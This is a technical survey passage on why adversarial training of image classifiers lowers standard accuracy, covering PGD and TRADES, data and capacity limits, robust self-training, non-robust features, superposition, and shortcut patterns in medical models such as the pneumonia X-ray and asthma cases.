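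Suppose one feature has an average lean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average lean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. The adversary can move the input by a total straight-line distance of up to 0.5.

| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 1 and 30 | 99.9% | 6% |
| Best against the adversary | 0.60 and 0.44 | 89% | 73% |

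Reaching the highest robust accuracy lowers standard accuracy by 11 points, and more data would not prevent this loss. But if both features had the same variance, $\tau$ would shrink both weights by the same factor, which would leave the predictions unchanged. The best ordinary classifier would then also be the most robust one.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on real photographs and tested them on pairs of classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The drop on Caltech-256 could be due to chance, since standard accuracy varied by nearly four points between the five runs. The drop on Tiny ImageNet is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may come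 from the training method or the amount of data, since the proof that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable covers only normally distributed classes.

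## Why robust training loses accuracy in practice

Researchers have explained why training fails to find classifiers that are both accurate and robust by pointing to too little data, networks that are too small, and the way learning algorithms generalize to inputs their training examples don't cover. These explanations suggest different remedies, and researchers have tried most of them on CIFAR-10, where robust training originally lowered standard accuracy by about eight percentage points.

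### How adversarial training and TRADES work

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its usual form, which alternates between searching for the most damaging change to an input and updating the network's weights.

The inner search uses a method called projected gradient descent. The gradient of the loss indicates whether making a pixel lighter or darker would increase the loss. The search moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and repeats:

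$$x^{t+1}=\text{Proj}_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t,y;\theta))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the search for the worst change to an image commonly takes ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, where 1 is the full range of brightness. If the search often missed the worst change, the network would learn to resist only weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches will seldom find a much worse change, although rare, isolated peaks in the loss could still exist.

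Adversarial training has no setting for how much standard accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added one in a method they called TRADES. For two classes, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the prediction. TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{\max_{x'}\,\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)}_{\text{stability}}\Big]$$

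where $x'$ ranges over the allowed alterations of $x$, and $\phi$ is a loss that shrinks as the quantity inside it grows. The accuracy term is small when the prediction for the unaltered image matches the label. The stability term is small when no allowed change would flip the prediction. A large $\lambda$ favours accuracy and a small one favours stability.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs on a line whose labels alternate between intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has 100% standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, while one that always predicts "positive" scores 50% on both. TRADES approaches the interval classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant one as $\lambda$ shrinks. No value of $\lambda$ gives high accuracy of both kinds, because the conflict is inherent in these data.

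### Robust learning can need far more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of normally distributed points with opposite averages. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, they found that one training example can be enough for an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed for a robust one grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

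To illustrate why robust training loses accuracy, suppose each example has 10,000 features, and each feature averages 1 or −1 depending on the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the sign of every feature in the negative examples, averages all the examples and uses that average as its weights. An adversary can change each feature by up to 0.5.

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
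|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

Weights estimated from one example are mostly noise. On a new case the errors largely cancel out, so standard accuracy is high. But the adversary's power grows with the sum of the weights' sizes, and noise increases that sum. The sum is about 40,700 with one example and 15,100 with ten, compared with 10,000 for the true weights. Robustness therefore requires much more precise weights than standard accuracy does, even though the true weights are both accurate and robust.

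*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves a "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples, there is a family of tasks on which ordinary learning reaches 100% standard accuracy but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large features, each 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed table assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches that label. A classifier that uses only the tiny feature has perfect standard accuracy, but an adversary can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier must therefore predict the label from the large features, which requires the table. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and if the table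 is random, they contain no information about the labels of the rest. The learner can do no better than chance on those, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

Real images are easier to learn than a random table because they contain patterns, but a test on CIFAR-10 found some resemblance between the two. The researchers kept only the 16 directions in which the images vary most and the many directions in which they vary least. On the remaining information, an ordinary network reached 86% standard accuracy, but a robust one reached only 35% robust accuracy.

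In experiments on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, doubling the number of training images raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. This measure is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof guarantees that no allowed change will alter the prediction. Training for longer on the same images helped much less. On the easier MNIST digits, the gains from extra data eventually shrank, so the gain of five points per doubling can't continue indefinitely.

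### Whether networks are too small

Robustness may also require a larger model. Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that the trade-off arises because model classes are too limited to contain a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even when one exists (described in Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*).

Suppose, for example, that an input has ten large yes-or-no features, whose parity is the label, and a tiny eleventh feature that also indicates the label. A decision tree with one split on the tiny feature is always right. If an adversary can alter that feature, a tree needs 1,024 leaves to be both accurate and robust. A limit of 100 leaves therefore does not reduce standard accuracy, but it prevents a tree from being both accurate and robust.

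Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a more general bound in 2021. Under broad conditions, fitting $n$ noisy training examples with a smooth function takes on the order of $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. A model can often fit the examples with roughly $n$ parameters, but its output may then change abruptly between nearby inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. The true requirement could be much lower because the pixels in a photograph don't vary independently. The bound covers only fitting the training data, so a large enough network may still do badly on new images.

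In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, robust networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certified robustness, but did much worse on test images. Network capacity was therefore not the limiting factor with 50,000 training images, although it could become one with far more data. It can also be one in small networks, because Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

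### How correct extra examples can mislead

Adversarial training in effect adds altered copies of the training images, which are correctly labeled if the changes don't affect what the right label is. Raghunathan and colleagues use a linear model with three features to show how even correctly labeled extra examples can make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Suppose the outcome is always $x_1+x_3$, so the second feature is irrelevant. When several sets of weights fit the examples, the learner uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Its only training example is $(0,0,1)$ with outcome 1, so its weights are $(0,0,1)$. Adding the correct example $(1,1,0)$, also with outcome 1, changes the weights to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The learner weights the first two features equally because they have equal values in both examples, which therefore don't show which one matters.

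If the three features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The new example improved the first weight but wrongly gave weight to the second feature, which varies much more. A third example, such as $(1,0,0)$ with outcome 1, would reduce the error to zero. The error therefore rises because there are too few examples to determine the weights, combined with a preference for small weights that doesn't suit these data.

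On this account, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as data are added, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss appear only as they added images. Both patterns could occur on the same task. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which, when attacks are weak enough, the loss first grows with more data and then disappears.

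More labelled images are expensive, but unlabelled ones can do much of the same work. An earlier paper by the same group, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), explains that an ordinary model trained on a few labels can label additional inputs well enough to use them in robust training. The method is called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
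3. Train a new model robustly on both sets.

In the three-feature example, suppose the allowed change turns $(0,0,1)$ into $(1,1,0)$. Robust self-training then fits weights whose predictions are unaffected by this change and stay close to the ordinary model's on unlabelled data. The second feature varies a lot in those data, so giving it a large weight would alter many predictions. The resulting weights are $(\tfrac{10}{11},\tfrac1{11},1)$, with an error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model it starts from. Its robust error also equals its standard error.

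Real networks gain less. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images with CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step search.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
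| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images also help the ordinary network, so the robust networks should be compared with its accuracy of 96.4%. Against that baseline, the images reduced the accuracy loss from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the loss from TRADES from 11.2 to 6.7. About two fifths of the loss disappeared in both cases, so at least that much was avoidable.

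Training for some kinds of robustness did not lower standard accuracy. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images instead of altering pixels, robust training slightly raised standard accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Scores on CIFAR-10 since 2017

Old and new robustness scores are hard to compare because the attacks have become stronger. Researchers now usually report accuracy against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained networks with several older methods and tested them against weak and strong attacks. Their TRADES network was 57.2% accurate against a ten-step search but 51.9% accurate against AutoAttack.

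Their results let us compare the early methods with the large networks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the scores below were measured with changes of up to 8/255 allowed per pixel.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2017), retrained in 2026 | 87.5% | 51.0% |
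| TRADES (2019), retrained in 2026 | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million parameters | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Standard and robust accuracy rose together, so the early networks were far from the best achievable combination. Much of the improvement came from synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to produce hundreds of millions of pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. One of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 93.3% standard and 71.7% robust accuracy.

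They also found that earlier teams had used their computing power inefficiently. The best previous network with the same type of architecture had 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million parameters scored about one percentage point higher because it was trained on more images. This agrees with the evidence that data was a tighter limit than capacity. With good synthetic images, however, it is most efficient to increase network size and the number of images at roughly the same rate.

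Harder tasks are much further from being solved. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the most robust network that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained had 48.0% standard accuracy and 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. They used no synthetic images, so these results don't show what large-scale training could achieve.

### Small gains from newer training methods

Several 2026 papers propose ways to reduce the accuracy loss without more data by changing how training treats difficult images. Wang, Ye and colleagues studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after a change only a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and choosing a suitable strength raised standard accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller changes for such images. It also blends two altered versions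 of an image and trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the unaltered versions.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, late in adversarial training, their network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training images and its robust accuracy on test images started to fall. They infer that the network was memorising those images' labels. Dropping hard images partway through training raised test accuracy, more so under adversarial training than ordinary training. Because it is hard to decide how many to drop, they propose keeping them all and training the network to make less confident predictions on the harder ones.

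The gains from RAAT are small. On CIFAR-10 with a standard 18-layer network, it reached 83.7% standard accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.4% and 47.7% for the best older method that the team retrained. Scores varied between runs by about as much as these differences. Combined with a stronger existing method, RAAT scored 82.8% and 51.7%, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the most robust competing method.

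The choice of attack can change which method appears better. A variant called RAAT++ beat the best retrained method by 2.3 points under an older attack but was 0.2 points behind it under AutoAttack. Reporting only the older attack would have misleadingly suggested progress.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start from networks already trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet. They find the 5% of weights that receive the largest gradients during a short round of adversarial training, then update only those. Under all four attacks they used, including AutoAttack, this made one network more robust than updating every weight did. It made two others nearly as robust as updating every weight did.

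They argue that robustness is concentrated in these few weights. Setting the weights to zero in a trained network cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also cut standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the weights matter a great deal for standard accuracy too. The method saves memory but hardly any computation, because it still calculates gradients for the whole network. Its scores are well below those of the large networks from 2024, so its main achievement is making robust training feasible on smaller machines.

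### Attacked images that people also misread

To estimate how far larger networks and more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{M^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With unlimited parameters and images, only $E$ remains. For perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

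They then examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer recognisably showed the labelled object. In 39% of these cases, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, as might happen if a picture labelled "horse" now looked like a different animal.

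If people would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be about 90%. This is close to the limit the formula predicts, but the agreement could be a coincidence. Three researchers are a very small sample, and they misread some of the unaltered pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on images designed to fool them.

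The unrecognisable images are still a fault in the test. A network that classifies such an image by what it now shows is marked wrong, so part of its measured error is spurious. Without the 727 images, the best network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Preliminary experiments suggest that attacks during training can also create such images, so that the network learns from wrong labels.

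Adversarial training once reduced standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. The best robust network from 2024 reaches 93.7%, which recovers about four fifths of that loss. This estimate is generous, because an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same images, might score above 95.2%, and the best ordinary models are now close to 100%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 51% to 74%, which closes a little under three fifths of the gap between 51% and the estimated human level of 90%.

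Training the best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics chips of 2024. This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even a figure a million times lower would be about a thousand times the computation used to train the 2024 network.

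## Accuracy gained from patterns that do not belong to the concept

When a robust or interpretable model scores ten points lower than an unconstrained one, the constraint has removed something that helped predict labels in the test set. It may have been knowledge of the concept (such as the shape of a dog's ears), a pattern that a faint change to the input can reverse, or a pattern that exists only because of how the data was collected. How much the lower score matters depends on which of these the model lost.

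### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they use real patterns that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed change:

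$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data but not under attack. In the synthetic data of Tsipras and colleagues, an attack changes the correlation between the label and the average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. The same attack lowers the strong feature's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.84.

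To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on normal images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, usually a wrong one.
3. They altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class and trained a new network on the results.

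To a person, the new training set contains pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They then tested the new network on normal, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every dog image has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs "cats" and would score close to zero on normal images. The network's 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the faint changes.

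The random version is harder to interpret. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust cues left in the altered images can explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy. Wallace (2019) found in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network trained on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels can still work on the normal test set. He treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors. On that reading, the new network partly inherits what the first one learned, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the images themselves contain.

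Adversarial training originally lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points, far less than the accuracy a network can get from fragile patterns alone. This is probably because robust and fragile patterns mostly identify the same images. A network that stops using fragile patterns can still classify most images by their visible shapes, and loses accuracy only on those where the shapes are not enough.

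### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without using any pattern that predicts the label. He trained one CIFAR-10 network $f$ as the target and ten more networks $f_i$ from different random starting points. He then looked for a small change that would make the target network choose a wrong class $t$ while the other ten still chose the correct class $y$, by minimising

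$$\mathcal{L}(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}(f_i,x',y)$$

He also repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each altered image the label of the next class in the list. The table shows his results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the altered images and tested on normal ones.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | New network predicts the true class | New network predicts the next class |
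|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's altered images fooled the target network almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. Ilyas and colleagues had never claimed that all successful attacks exploit useful features. Nakkiran's result also fits their finding that architectures which learned more from their relabelled images were easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

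The first row also qualifies the original result. With the standard attack, Nakkiran's new network followed the visible shapes more often than the fragile patterns. When he instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, the order reversed, with 33.2% for the true class and 27.3% for the next one. How much a network learns from fragile patterns therefore depends on how the experimenter alters the images.

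Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that matches it on all real data but changes wildly between data points. The formal definition counts such functions as non-robust features, so every data source has them, and the definition alone cannot show that photographs contain fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the intuitive idea, but these artificial functions would not explain why a network trained on their relabelled images can classify normal ones.

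In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell black images from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier that uses overall brightness is as accurate as the wrong labels allow, and it resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could flip almost every test prediction. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. When vulnerability comes from overfitting like this, removing the vulnerability should not reduce accuracy on new images.

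### Whether fragile patterns are useful for anything else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile patterns also help networks that learn without labels. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that keeps only the patterns a robust classifier uses, and another that keeps only those an ordinary classifier uses. They trained networks on each version with labels and with three methods that use none: matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal signals and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on normal images.

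In the worst of the four cases, the robust patterns kept 79% of the normal accuracy and the fragile ones kept 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, fragile patterns kept 65% when the network learned from labels but only 14% when it learned to remove noise. Robust patterns kept 88% and 86%, respectively.

Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features. Their experiment supports the claim about training better than the claim that the patterns are not real features. They extracted the patterns from classifiers trained with labels, and a faint signal that only separates cats from dogs would do little to help a network fill in missing patches. The signal may still predict the label of new photographs. Discarding it reduces accuracy on photographs from the same source, but matters much less to a team that wants to reuse the network for something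 else.

They also re-examined a second claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on the robust version of the data produces a fairly robust network. One network trained this way was only about 12% accurate under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255. Cleaning the data is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training, and fragile patterns in the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

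### Features that share dimensions

Two groups have recently traced part of the vulnerability to the way networks store features. Each layer of a network has a limited number of dimensions, meaning separate numbers it can hold, and often has to represent more features than that. It can do this by giving every feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then the network's reading of feature $j$ is

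$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other directions. A photograph in which three of those features are fully active adds 0.15 to the reading for whiskers. An attacker who raises all 200 features by 0.05 adds 0.5, half of what real whiskers would produce.

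Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to identify the class with the most total evidence. Each input listed evidence for several classes, and the network had to pass all of it through a narrow layer. From the overlaps between directions in that layer, they calculated the most damaging change to an input. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the changes found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

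The account also explains why attacks on one network often work on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, each network arranged its directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. The share rose to 98% when certain classes tended to appear together, because the networks then learned nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained larger networks on CIFAR-10. With only two dimensions before the last step, the overlaps between classes predicted well which other classes an attack would also strengthen or weaken (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation was 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes near the output therefore explains little of a CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability when the network has a dimension for each class. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, which this test doesn't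 measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they trained a second network to break its internal signals into separate features. This worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. However, a robust network that had only stopped using fragile patterns would also have fewer features to store, so the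 result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues equally well.

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the trade-off is unavoidable, because overlapping directions let a small network perform like a larger one. This holds only for a network of fixed size, since a wide enough network could keep its features separate and in principle avoid the loss of accuracy. If the loss instead comes from fragile patterns in the data, a wider network won't recover it, because no robust model of any size can rely on those patterns.

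### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

A useful pattern can also fail without an adversary, when the model is applied to data from another source. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

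A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two hospitals. But a model that ranked patients only by their hospital would have scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

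To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
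| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

If a constraint had stopped the network in the third row from recognising the hospital, its AUC would probably have dropped from 0.899 to about 0.74, an apparent loss of 16 points. The same constraint would probably have improved its score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but all four networks trained on unequal rates scored lower there than the balanced one.

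The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than that of a network trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725). Combining the hospitals may well have improved the model. But the AUC of 0.931 was misleading, and anyone comparing the network with a more constrained model would have used that figure as the baseline.

Such a shortcut is difficult to remove from the images. The network often recognised the hospital by a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but cropping out the token would leave many other clues. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

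Testing at other hospitals is a better safeguard, if those hospitals differ in ways that affect the model. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that networks for detecting COVID-19 worked on images from another hospital when both hospitals' X-ray machines had the same type of response function, which relates X-ray exposure to image brightness. The networks failed when the types were different.

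Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that uses the tube as a shortcut could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

### How a readable rule exposed the asthma pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) made famous a pneumonia model with a fault of this kind. In the mid-1990s, researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to a summary by Verma and Gill, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

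The researchers had also trained a model made of simple rules on the same data. It was less accurate than the neural network, but anyone could read it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account from AAAS, reports that the model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. This seemed absurd, so the team asked the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) explains in *Transparent ML* that doctors considered asthmatic patients to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. These patients also tended to seek help sooner.

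Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care lowers this to 5%, and that 10% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records will learn a risk of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others. Both numbers are correct for past patients, so a test on more records from any hospital with the same policy would confirm them. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the asthmatic patients, whose risk of dying there is 20%.

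The team decided against the neural network and used logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern, but its weights were readable, so the team could easily find the weight for asthma and correct it. Caruana thought the neural network had probably learned the pattern too. Even if someone had removed it, he argued, the network might have contained other harmful patterns that the rules had not revealed. Explaining the network after training might not have exposed those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

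Nobody knows how much of the network's nine-point lead came from patterns like the asthma one. Some of it may have come from a real ability to recognise patients in danger, which the hospital then went without. Retraining can also bring a deleted pattern back. If the records list inhalers, a model retrained without the asthma column may learn that inhalers lower the risk.

The asthma rule is only one success, so it does not show how often people who can read a model notice its faults. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested this by asking participants to estimate apartment sale prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Some predictions were badly wrong. The two-feature model overestimated one apartment's price by 541,000, or 83% of the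 actual price.

People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who could see how a model worked were somewhat worse at noticing and correcting its large errors than people who saw only its predictions, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

The pneumonia team examined a general rule before anyone used the model and could consult doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma, whereas the participants in the experiment judged one apartment at a time and had no such expertise. Readability may therefore help experts check a model before use more than it helps ordinary users catch a bad prediction. The evidence that it helps experts is still thin, because an example of a fault that someone found doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

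### How often a shortcut must fail before the constraint pays off

Even if a team knows that a model uses a shortcut, the constrained model isn't always the better choice. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a model that uses the shortcut is 95% accurate on the benchmark. A constrained model that uses only stable features is 85% accurate. In use, the shortcut stops working for a share $s$ of cases, and the first model is then right only half the time. The stable features work as well as before. The first model's accuracy becomes

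$$0.95\,(1-s)+0.50\,s=0.95-0.45\,s$$

which equals 0.85 when $s$ is $0.10/0.45$, or about 22%.

| Share of cases where the shortcut fails | Model with the shortcut | Model with stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 85% |
| 22% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |

If the shortcut fails in fewer than 22% of cases, the constraint lowers accuracy, even though the extra accuracy comes from a pattern outside the concept. At a failure rate of 10%, the constrained model makes 5.5 more errors per hundred cases. The threshold is lower when a failed shortcut points to the wrong class instead of leaving the model to guess. If accuracy on the affected cases falls to 5%, the two models are equally accurate at a failure rate of 11%.

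Average accuracy can also hide who receives the wrong answers. If the 10% of cases all come from one hospital, the model with the shortcut is no better than a coin toss there, while the constrained model is right 85% of the time. That hospital has good reason to prefer the constrained model even though it is less accurate overall.

The same calculation works for attacks. Based on the CIFAR-10 scores that Raghunathan and colleagues reported, plain adversarial training gives higher overall accuracy than ordinary training if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. For the best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, the threshold is only about 2%. These figures are rough because the two groups used different attacks. The share of altered images may be below 2% in a photo album that nobody has a reason to attack, but a filter for banned images might face constant attacks.

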